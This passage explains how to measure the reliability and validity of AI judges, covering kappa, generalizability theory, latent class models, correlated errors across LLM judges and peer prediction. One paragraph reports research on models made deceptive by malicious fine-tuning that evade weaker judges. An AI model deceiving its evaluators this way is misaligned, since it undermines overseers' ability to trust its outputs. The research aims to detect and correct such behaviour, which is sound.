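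Scoring severity also shifted between the older and newer model in all five pairs that Sunkavalli compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see scores fall even if its students wrote just as well. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift without changing the agreement between judge and human, but agreement changed too in four of the five pairs. A school can watch for shifts by keeping a fixed set of essays and scoring them again after each update. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest, of 19 points, needed about 100.

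The audit's results on *halo* are less clear. Halo is an overall impression influencing marks that should be separate, as when a teacher who likes a student's elegant sentences also gives a high mark for the argument. The planned comparison suggested that the AI judges had more halo than trained people, but the AI marked Portuguese essays and the people marked English ones. When Sunkavalli compared both on the same English essays, no AI judge had more halo than the worse of the two people. It is therefore still unclear whether AI judges have more halo than people. Asking for each mark in a separate request is worth doing either way, because it roughly halved the halo in the cheaper models.

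### Dividing up the variation

Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus a single error term. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, divides the error by source. In the simplest design, every judge scores every item on several occasions. The investigator estimates how much of the variation comes from differences between items, between judges, and so on. Sunkavalli did this for the Portuguese essays.

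| Source of variation | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | Some essays score higher with judges in general |
| Essay topic | 3.5% | Essays on some topics score higher |
| Judge | 16.7% | Some judges are more severe with every essay |
| Judge and topic together | 1.0% | Some judges are more severe on particular topics |
| Judge and essay together | 14.3% | Judges disagree about particular essays |
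| Occasion | 7.8% | A judge scores the same essay differently when asked again |

Versions have no row of their own because the analysis counted each version as a separate judge. Some of the judges' share is therefore due to differences between versions. An investigator would need several versions of each model to separate these differences from differences between models.

These estimates also show which kind of repetition is worth paying for. Averaging over several judges divides all the variation that involves judges by the number of judges. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the variation between occasions. With J judges and R runs each, the error variance of an essay's average score is:

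error variance = (judge + judge-and-topic + judge-and-essay) / J + occasion / (J × R)

The four estimates, in squared points, are 4,048, 245, 3,471 and 1,877. A single score from one judge therefore has a typical error of 98 points, the square root of the estimates' sum. Averaging ten scores from the same judge lowers this only to 89 points. Averaging one score from each of three judges lowers it to 57, with less than a third as many calls.

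But "error" here means distance from the average score that judges of this kind would give, and those judges could all be wrong in the same direction. Eleven of the 12 judges were more severe than the human scorers. Averaging all 12 would still leave the scores about 88 points too low by the human standard.

The best design also depends on what the overseer wants to know. Messing applied the theory to a safety benchmark, AILuminate, where the goal was an average safety rating rather than a score for each answer. The choice of judge contributed 43.8 per cent of the variance of that average, and disagreement between judges about particular answers contributed another 16.7 per cent. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5 per cent. Random differences between runs hardly mattered, because averaging over many answers largely cancels them out, but it doesn't cancel out a judge's severity.

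Collecting more data with one judge can make the results look more precise than they are. Messing simulated evaluations with one judge and one prompt, using comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95 per cent confidence intervals had narrowed around one judge's result and contained the target only 78 per cent of the time.

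### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges can agree often merely because both give the same verdict most of the time. Suppose each calls 90 of 100 answers "good", and they agree about 84 of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still both say "good" about 81 answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "bad" about one (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82 by chance. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

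kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The figure is low here because each judge called ten answers bad, but they agreed on only two of them. If the company wants judges to catch dangerous advice, 84 per cent agreement should not reassure it. If each judge had called half the answers good, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 84 per cent would have given a kappa of 0.68.

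Some researchers consider it a fault that kappa depends on how common each verdict is. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper about extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6 per cent of the time and never differed by more than a point. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its labels are unevenly distributed, and uses alternatives such as PABAK, which for two categories fixes chance agreement at 50 per cent. In the example above, PABAK would be a respectable 0.68, although the judges hardly agree about which answers are bad. Kappa is more informative there, but it can vary widely when one verdict is rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both raw agreement and kappa for this reason. Publishing how often each combination of verdicts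 occurred would be even better, because readers could then calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for all 21 judges, using the benchmarks' own labels as the second rater. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels on 66 per cent of pairs, where a coin toss would agree on about half, and its kappa was 0.28. The average gap between raw agreement and kappa was 24 percentage points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, another set of paired answers.

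Norman and colleagues' headline result is a gap of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, but this probably exaggerates the effect of chance. The raw agreement excludes pairs that the experts called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, so 85 per cent agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the ties. Their advice to report kappa still holds. So does their advice to use more than one benchmark, because Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

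### How unreliability limits a correlation

Unreliability also limits how strongly a score can correlate with another measure, because random error spreads out both sets of numbers without making them rise and fall together. If the errors are unrelated, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if an AI judge has a reliability of 0.9 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73, even if both measure the same quality.

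A modest correlation between an AI judge and a human rater can be better than it looks, because human raters also disagree with each other. In the English part of the essay audit, the best AI judges' scores had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.69 with one human rater's, depending on the set of essays. A second human's scores had a correlation of only 0.62 to 0.77 with that rater's.

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed correcting for this by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling. If the judge's scores and the human ratings correlate at 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.50 / 0.73, or about 0.68. This estimates what the correlation would be if neither measure had random error.

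The corrected correlation depends heavily on which estimate of reliability one uses. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a review of attractiveness ratings, starts with an observed correlation of 0.70 and corrects it to 0.96 using one published estimate and to 0.83 using another. The estimates can differ even more for an AI judge, whose reliability might be 0.99 across repeated runs and far lower across different judges. Sometimes the reliability is little more than a guess. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, researchers who combined studies of job performance often had no reliability figure for a study's ratings, and used 0.60. Dividing by the square root of 0.60 raises every correlation by 29 per cent.

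Corrected correlations can also be far from the true value in small studies. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows that related errors can make a correlation too high. If an AI judge and the human raters both favour long answers, part of their correlation comes from that shared preference, and the correction raises the correlation further. Even a sound correction only estimates the correlation for a judge without random error, and the company's judge has random error.

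### When a reliability figure describes the answers

A low reliability figure doesn't always mean the judge is poor. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points it might contain. Zhu chose which points went into each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points were present, and returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers.

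Zhu calculated KR-20, a reliability statistic that reflects how strongly the items on a checklist vary together. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked just as unreliable. In a simulation, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.7 per cent and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

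This happens because reliability depends on how large the real differences are relative to the error. A bathroom scale that is off by up to a kilogram can rank the members of a family by weight, but it will rank a group of jockeys badly because they all weigh about the same, even though the scale is just as accurate. For the same reason, the essays' share of the variation in the audit would probably have been different with a more uniform set of essays.

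Zhu criticises *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) on these grounds. The paper treats different wordings of a prompt as repeated measurements of one quality, and counts a model as basically unfit to judge if the resulting reliability is under 0.7. Varying the wording does provide information about the judge, but a fixed threshold is hard to defend when reliability also depends on the answers being judged. An overseer should at least ask how varied those answers were.

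The judge's error rates were much more useful because they showed that it was too lenient. It accepted 10.4 per cent of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present. But Zhu could calculate these rates only because the correct verdicts were available, and they usually aren't for helpfulness or stress.

### Why a repeatable score can be wrong

A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time it saw the same input. Qwen 3 8B was somewhat like this, with near-perfect reliability across runs and a strong position bias. Averaging repeated runs would only have made the biased result more stable.

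A judge can pass an additional consistency test and still often fail to identify the better answer. Usami and colleagues gave judges pairs of identical answers, for which the only sensible verdict is a tie. Qwen2.5-32B called a tie on all 102 pairs, as would a program that always said "tie". When they gave it pairs of different answers and a strict prompt, it chose the one that the benchmark counted as better only 59 per cent of the time.

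A score can pass all five checks and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the company rated helpfulness by counting words. The count would be the same on every run, in either order, and however the instructions were worded. Another word counter would give the same count, and so would next year's version. But a long answer with a false dosage would score higher than a short answer with the right one.

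## Estimating accuracy from agreement among raters

Unlike Zhu, most developers who test an AI judge don't know the correct verdicts. They usually ask several people to rate each item, treat the majority rating as correct, and report how often the judge matches it. This handles slips well. If three people check whether a text mentions a dosage and one overlooks it, the other two outvote that person. But a majority vote also overrules people who disagree for good reasons.

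### When more than one rating is defensible

Suppose 100 people each have to label a short, correct answer to a tax question "helpful" or "not helpful". Thirty choose "helpful" and 70 choose "not helpful", so the majority label is "not helpful". All 70 may think the answer is plainly unhelpful. Or only 40 may think so, while the other 30 find either label reasonable and choose "not helpful" because they have to pick one. In the second case, 60 of the 100 people would accept "helpful", so a company that releases an answer when at least half its raters would accept it as helpful should release this one. But the company can't distinguish the two cases from the votes alone.

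*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater may consider several ratings of the same item correct. It compares *forced choice*, where a rater selects one option, with *response set* elicitation, where a rater marks every option that seems reasonable. Many patterns of response sets would produce the same forced choices, so collecting more forced choices doesn't reveal which pattern is the real one.

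The preprint *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) compares ways for a developer to choose an AI judge, using 11 existing rating tasks and nine commercial language models. A judge picked by its agreement with forced-choice ratings could perform as much as 31 per cent worse than one picked by comparing response sets. The judges were tested on deciding which chatbot answers to suppress and on estimating what share of answers had some property, such as toxicity.

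The 31 per cent is a worst case that depends on an assumption about the human raters. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues asked the models for both forced choices and response sets, then calculated the people's response sets under a range of assumptions. The key assumption is how often someone who picks the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. In the tax example, this rate is either zero or 30 out of 70. In the preprint, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until the rate reached about 20 to 30 per cent. Nobody knows the rate for most rating tasks, and it varied widely among the models, ranging from 10 to 53 per cent on one task about whether summaries were fluent.

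The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and tell raters exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, the developer can ask for response sets. A developer who already has thousands of forced choices can ask people to rate about 100 of the items both ways and use the results to adjust the rest. This worked almost as well in the experiments. The method needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't directly apply to a score from 0 to 100.

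### Estimating error rates without the right answers

A *latent class model* is a statistical model that treats the correct answer to each item as unknown and estimates the raters' accuracy from how often they agree with each other. A rater who keeps disagreeing with several good raters is probably wrong more often than they are.

Suppose three AI judges each decide which of two answers, A or B, is more helpful, for many pairs. A verdict for A counts as +1 and a verdict for B as −1, and the unknown correct verdict is coded the same way. Suppose also that each judge's error rate is the same whether A or B is better, and that the judges' errors are independent given the truth, so one judge getting a pair wrong doesn't change the probability that another did.

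Multiplying two judges' verdicts gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of pairs, the average product is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Judges 1 and 3 agree on 66 per cent, which gives 0.32, and judges 2 and 3 agree on 62 per cent, which gives 0.24.

Now let s be a judge's accuracy minus its error rate, so that a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time has s = 0.8. This is the average product of the judge's verdict and the correct verdict. Because the errors are independent, the average product for two judges equals their two values of s multiplied together:

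s1 × s2 = 0.48

s1 × s3 = 0.32

s2 × s3 = 0.24

Multiplying the top two lines and dividing by the bottom one gives s1² = 0.64, so s1 is 0.8. Then s2 is 0.6 and s3 is 0.4. These values correspond to accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent for the three judges, calculated without knowing any of the correct verdicts.

The equations also have a solution in which every s is negative and the accuracies are 10, 20 and 30 per cent, because judges who are nearly always wrong agree with each other as often as judges who are nearly always right. Anyone using the equations has to rule out this solution by assumption. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI judges, describes doing so by siding with the majority vote.

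The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Suppose judges 1 and 2 both favour long answers. Their accuracies are still 90 and 80 per cent, but they are now both wrong on eight pairs in 100, instead of the two expected if their errors were independent. This raises their agreement to 86 per cent and the average product to 0.72. Their agreement with judge 3 stays the same. The formula now gives s1² = 0.72 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.96.

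| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Estimate when errors are independent | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Estimate when judges 1 and 2 share a bias | 99% | 87% | 66% |

The shared bias makes judges 1 and 2 look better than they are and makes judge 3, which doesn't share it, look worse. These agreement rates don't reveal the error, because three equations with three unknowns fit them perfectly.

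A fourth judge allows a partial check. Suppose this judge is 75 per cent accurate and makes independent errors. If all four judges' errors were independent, multiplying the product for judges 1 and 2 by the product for judges 3 and 4 would give the same result as multiplying the product for judges 1 and 3 by the product for judges 2 and 4. With the shared bias, the results are 0.144 and 0.096. The mismatch shows that some errors are related, but the same mismatch would appear if judges 3 and 4 shared the bias instead.

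Real raters may also be lenient or severe, and there may be more than two possible labels. Dawid and Skene published a method for such cases in 1979, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends when at least three raters agree only modestly. The method gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table showing how likely the rater is to give each label, depending on which label is correct. It starts with a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates from that guess. It then uses the error rates to calculate how probable each label is for each item, uses those probabilities to estimate the error rates again, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The method gives more weight to raters who seem reliable, but it still assumes that raters' errors are independent given the correct label.

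### Two tests for burnout

Two tests can be enough if researchers use them in two populations. Hui and Walter showed this in 1980 for medical tests. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. *Prevalence* is the share of people who have the condition. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the formula for the share of a population that tests positive twice:

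both positive = sensitivity 1 × sensitivity 2 × prevalence + (1 − specificity 1) × (1 − specificity 2) × (1 − prevalence)

The part before the plus sign covers cases that both tests detect, and the part after it covers healthy people whom both tests wrongly flag. Similar formulas cover the other three combinations of results. The four shares add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. The method works only if prevalence differs between the populations, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors are independent given whether the person has the condition.

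Shoman, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests*, applied this to burnout, for which no accepted standard exists. Each of 42 Swiss and 100 Belgian patients filled in a questionnaire, the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, and a doctor completed a form ending with a judgement of whether the patient had burnout. An earlier Swiss study had treated the questionnaire as correct and put the specificity of the doctors' form at 0.29, which would mean that doctors found burnout in 71 per cent of the people who didn't have it. The latent class model put the form's specificity at 0.82 and its sensitivity at 0.91, and both figures at 0.73 for the questionnaire. By these estimates, much of the disagreement came from errors in the questionnaire.

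It is reasonable not to assume that a questionnaire is perfect, but the new figures are uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval for the form's specificity of 0.59 to 1.00. The assumptions behind them are also doubtful. Doctors complete the form partly from what patients tell them, so a patient who exaggerates could cause errors in both the form and the questionnaire. Belgian doctors completed the form during the consultation or right afterwards, while Swiss doctors did so later from their reports, which may have made their forms less accurate.

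Shoman and colleagues checked for related errors by adding two terms to the model, and found no clear sign of them. But the model then had to estimate eight unknowns from six independent numbers, so the results depended partly on the researchers' assumptions. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe the same difficulty with diagnostic tests for animals that work on the same biological principle. Even tests that work differently can have related errors if they all miss mild cases. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring such links can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence.

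### AI judges tend to make the same mistakes

AI judges are particularly unlikely to make independent errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes this to overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompt templates.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct, and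 it underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of judges contains. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

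effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent of 1,000 items. The actual panel was right on 72.0 per cent, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting judges by accuracy closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the actual panel and the independent one, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers.

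Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings that went against the human vote, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. However, the effective number of votes was also about two when Kohli's judges compared pairs of chatbot answers.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each model chose the better answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. The correlation did little damage on these pairs because errors were rare, and the majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time. On 300 pairs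 from a safety dataset, the models' average accuracy was only 71 per cent, and the majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time.

Using judges from different companies may not help much. In the same study, errors were about as strongly related across frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The errors of frontier models were much less related to those of small open-weight models (0.07). A mixed panel of 11 judges was worth 3.8 votes on the RewardBench pairs, but its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the three frontier models alone. The panel did better than those three on the safety pairs.

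Shared errors can also make a difference between two chatbots look more certain than it is. This can happen when ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers and the results are treated as 1,000 separate observations. In up to 28 per cent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, treating every judgement as separate made one set of answers look significantly better when treating each pair as a single observation did not.

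Voting works well for some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among models to choose between candidate solutions to problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, this did as well as a perfect selector would have with the same candidates. There are many ways to get such a problem wrong, and models that fail rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Wrong answers coincide more often when models choose from a list of options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. A judge deciding which of two answers is more helpful can be wrong in only one way, so any two judges that are wrong about the same pair will agree.

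### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

*Peer prediction* uses agreement less directly. It rewards participants for information that helps predict what others will say, which gives them a reason to be honest even when nobody has an answer key. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

Suppose models A and B both answer a question, and a third model, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert, forecasts B's answer. The expert first gives a 50 per cent probability to the answer B actually gave, then raises it to 80 per cent after reading A's answer. A's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one, which is about 0.47. A would have scored zero if its answer had not changed the forecast, and −0.92 if it had lowered the probability to 20 per cent. Each model's final score is its average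 over all the other models and all the experts.

A is rewarded when its answer helps the expert predict B's answer, even if the two answers disagree. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes other people will make, so a correct answer may help to predict a wrong one. The expert can also be much weaker than the models it scores, since it only has to make predictions.

Qiu and colleagues rely on a theorem that honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward on average. The theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues show that it still holds approximately when beliefs differ, provided there are many participants and experts, and their beliefs come from the same distribution.

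Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction scores to retrain a model with eight billion parameters that malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance when they assessed deceptive models five to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction worked well with size gaps like these.

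But Qiu and colleagues checked truthfulness with questions that have known answers, and helpfulness has no such answers. In their theorem, an honest answer is one that reports what the participant believes, so if most models believe the same falsehood, repeating it will help to predict the others and earn a good score. The theorem also assumes each participant has a single private answer, which it can report or distort. A judge of helpfulness can see other things, such as which answer is longer. If every judge reported the longer answer instead, their reports would predict each other almost perfectly and score higher than honest judgments of helpfulness.

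### Using a small trusted sample

Developers need some correct verdicts to estimate shared errors directly. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend a small set of trusted examples, which developers can use to measure each judge's accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), using such a set to correct the scores of a whole panel of judges is usually better than using it to select the most accurate judges.

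Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how a small sample can correct the results from a much larger one. Suppose an AI judge marks 20 per cent of 10,000 chatbot answers as wrong. People check 100 other answers from the same chatbot, and the judge marks those too. It catches 80 per cent of the answers that the people consider wrong (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those they consider right (its false positive rate). The chatbot's real failure rate is then:

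failure rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate) = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 0.14

The judge's errors had made the chatbot look worse than it was, but the correction for them is only as precise as the small checked sample allows. If 86 of the 100 checked answers were right, the judge wrongly flagged about nine of those 86. In a different sample it might well have wrongly flagged four, which would put the failure rate at about 20 per cent, or 13, which would put it at about 8 per cent. Having the judge mark another million answers would barely narrow that range.

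*Noisy but Valid* builds this uncertainty into a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a safety limit, so an imprecise estimate makes the system harder to approve. In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 from a judge, every practical method did worse than one given the judge's exact error rates. If the judge is poor enough, using only the human labels works better. *Prediction-powered inference* instead measures the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels on the small sample, then subtracts it from the judge's result. It often gives more precise results, but it doesn't show whether the judge tends to miss errors or report ones that aren't there.

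The saving in human labels can be limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half. Overseers of the most capable models will often have no judge more capable than the model they are evaluating.

A judge's error rates may also change with the material. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against applying error rates measured on one AI agent to another, because they can depend on the records of the agents' actions that the judge reads. For example, a judge that overlooks mistakes in long texts will miss more of them in a wordy chatbot's answers than in a terse one's. The paper recommends correcting the result only where the trusted sample covers the system being evaluated, and otherwise reporting a range. It also recommends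 that people keep checking a random sample of new cases.

### What the raters have in common

A pharmacist with a reference book can supply trusted labels for whether an answer gives the right dosage, but trusted labels for helpfulness are people's ratings, and those people may share a bias with each other and with the AI judge. If so, using their labels to correct the judge's results brings the results closer to the ratings these people would give, including their bias.

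Latent class models have the same limitation. Suppose the three judges from the earlier example ignore helpfulness and try to pick the longer answer, succeeding 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. They will agree on 74, 66 and 62 per cent of pairs, just as before, and the formula will again give accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent, but these are now accuracies at picking the longer answer. If the longer answer is the more helpful one in 60 per cent of pairs, and the judges' errors are unrelated to which pairs those are, the judges pick the more helpful answer only 58, 56 and 54 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth judge who also went by length would not reveal the problem, because all the products would match.

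In this example, the judges' errors are independent given which answer is longer, but the developer gave the hidden class the wrong name. Shoman and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty about burnout. Their model assumes that a positive result means the same thing on both tests, which they consider open to debate. If the doctors and the questionnaire were both mainly detecting depression, the model could fit the results just as well, but the figures would describe how accurately the two tests detect depression.

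## Comparing the score with other measures

Three judges who all score answers by length can agree with each other as often as three who score by helpfulness. To find out what the judges are scoring, an overseer has to compare their scores with something other than more judges' scores. One option is another measure of helpfulness, such as asking users a week later whether the answer solved their problem. Psychologists call agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct *convergent evidence*. The overseer can also compare the scores with word counts. A weak association between a score and something it should differ from is *discriminant evidence*. If the judges' scores correlate 0.4 with users' later reports and 0.9 with word counts, the scores mostly measure length.

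### The trait-by-method matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, combined both comparisons in one table. They treat every test as a trait joined to a method. Scores on a questionnaire about honesty depend partly on honesty and partly on how people fill in questionnaires, since some will agree with almost any statement. *Method variance* is variation in scores that comes from the method of measurement rather than the construct. Halo is an early example. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike thought a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices was unreasonably high, though intelligent teachers may in fact have better voices. To find out, an investigator needs to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

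Campbell and Fiske have four requirements for the resulting correlations, which they illustrate with invented scores for traits A, B and C.

| Requirement | Values in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Two methods of measuring the same trait agree, strongly enough to be worth pursuing | A by method 1 and A by method 2 correlate 0.57 |
| They agree better than different traits measured by different methods | A by method 1 and B by method 2 correlate only 0.22 |
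| They agree better than different traits measured by the same method | A and B correlate 0.51 by method 1, which is just low enough, but 0.68 by method 2, which is too high |
| The traits are related in the same pattern whatever the method | A and B are the most closely related pair by every method (0.51, 0.68 and 0.67) |

A test of courtesy should agree better with another test of courtesy than with a different kind of test of honesty, but Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed to meet even this requirement. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test of the same four traits. The children's ratings of different traits correlated 0.63 to 0.78, nearly as high as the reliability of the ratings. Ratings of a trait correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with word-association scores for the same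 trait. Classmates may mostly have been rating how much they liked each other.

The best results came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Assessment staff also rated them. For assertiveness, staff ratings correlated 0.71 with teammates' ratings and 0.48 with self-ratings, and teammates' ratings correlated 0.46 with self-ratings. The last figure is the most trustworthy, because the staff had seen the other ratings. Teammates' ratings of assertiveness correlated no more than 0.37 with their ratings of four other traits, so assertiveness met the requirements. It did less well when compared with talkativeness, a more similar trait. Trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated 0.48 with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were, slightly higher than the 0.46 correlation with their teammates' ratings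 of assertiveness.

Discriminant evidence depends on which other constructs the investigator includes. Two methods that clearly differ can be enough to show convergence, but no study can show that a trait is distinct from every other trait. A developer can make a stress score look very distinct by comparing it only with unrelated measures, such as shoe size.

### An example with stress and fatigue

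Suppose a company uses an AI model to score its employees' stress and fatigue from their messages, and asks the employees to rate both themselves. The correlations are:

| | AI stress | AI fatigue | Self-reported stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fatigue | 0.70 | | |
| Self-reported stress | 0.15 | 0.12 | |
| Self-reported fatigue | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The two measures of stress hardly agree, with a correlation of only 0.15. A correlation that small would be distinguishable from zero with 1,000 employees but not with 100, and either way the measures would share only about 2 per cent of their variation. The two measures of fatigue correlate more strongly, at 0.30.

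Stress also fails the next requirement, because the AI's stress score correlates better with reported fatigue (0.20) than with reported stress (0.15). Fatigue passes, because the AI's fatigue score correlates 0.30 with reported fatigue, which is higher than both 0.20 and 0.12. Neither construct passes the comparison within a method, because the AI's stress and fatigue scores correlate 0.70 with each other and the two self-reports correlate 0.45, both well above 0.15 and 0.30. Two constructs form only one pair, so nobody can check the pattern of relations.

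Before concluding that the AI's score is at fault, the company should check how reliable the questions are. If the stress question has a reliability of 0.5 and the fatigue question 0.9, correcting for unreliability raises both correlations, 0.15 for stress and 0.20 for fatigue, to about 0.21. The AI's stress score would then be as closely related to fatigue as to stress, rather than more closely.

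Method variance is the likely reason for the 0.70. For example, the AI may give high scores for both stress and fatigue to anyone who writes short, gloomy messages. Some of the 0.70 may be real, since stressed people often sleep badly. The matrix puts a limit on how much. Assume that each score is the sum of a part due to its construct, a part due to its method and random error, and that the two methods have nothing else in common. The real link between stress and fatigue then contributes something to the 0.70 and something to the 0.45, and these contributions satisfy:

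(real part of 0.70) × (real part of 0.45) = 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.024

This holds because each side equals the square of the true correlation between stress and fatigue, multiplied by how strongly each of the four scores reflects its construct. If the self-reports' correlation of 0.45 is all real, the real part of the AI's 0.70 is 0.024 / 0.45, or about 0.05, and method variance accounts for the other 0.65. If the AI's 0.70 is all real, only about 0.03 of the self-reports' 0.45 is. At least one of the two methods must therefore contribute a lot of method variance, but these correlations can't show which.

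Human ratings have method variance too, so the AI is not necessarily at fault when its scores disagree with them. In Sunkavalli's audit, the measure of halo on one set of English essays was 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers, and the median for the AI judges was 0.19.

When two methods of measuring a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations. Both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. All three have been proposed to explain such disagreements with smartwatches.

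### Reported stress and the watch's stress score

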